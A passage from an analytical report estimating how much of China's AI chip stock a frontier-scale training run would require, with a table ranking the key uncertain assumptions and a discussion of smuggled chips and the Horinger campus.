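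ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their computing more than any American lab does is stronger, and the figures support it. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days at 30 percent efficiency would take about 220,000 H100e, or 9 percent of China's stock, and matching the 1.3e27 FLOP that one forum estimate gives for the newest American models would take about 560,000, or 23 percent. If the United States still has about five times as much AI computing power as China, as the AI Futures Project estimated for 2024, Colossus 2 holds about 12 percent of the American stock. To train a 1.3e27 FLOP model, China would then need to put about twice that share of its own stock into one project.

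### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how much each one, moved across its plausible range, changes the size of the run.

| Assumption | Range | Change in run size |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits the chips | One site to state pooling | 5 times |
| Training efficiency | 12% to 50% | 4 times |
| ByteDance's holding (one-owner case) | 125,000 to 500,000 H100e | 4 times |
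| Share of 910Cs the state could free | 30% to all | 3 times |
| Size of the largest cluster on one site | 40,000 to 123,000 H100e | 3 times |
| Length of the run | 90 to 180 days | 2 times |
| Number format, on chips that support 8-bit training | 16-bit or 8-bit | Up to 2 times |
| Recovery from failures at 100,000 chips | 45% or 13% of time lost | 1.6 times |
| Loss from linking a few large sites | A few percent | Under 1.1 times |
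| National stock | 1.8 to 4 million H100e | None for one site |

Whether a run uses one site or chips pooled by the state is a political choice, so better measurement won't settle it. Someone already knows most of the other uncertain facts. Meituan, for instance, knows how efficient its run on 50,000 accelerators was, and publishing that figure would narrow the range for every case that relies on Huawei chips.

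The national stock comes last because it affects only Horinger's percentage. Epoch AI estimated the size of the campus from satellite images, so that estimate would be the same whether China had 2 million H100e or 4 million. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* puts smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. The low figure would make the national total 2.1 million and Horinger's share 3.8 percent, and the high figure would make them 3.4 million and 2.4 percent. Smuggled chips matter more for the one-owner case. A company that had quietly gathered 100,000 Blackwells at one site would hold 250,000 H100e of the best training hardware in the country, three times as much as Horinger, and public estimates of Chinese sites might have missed it.
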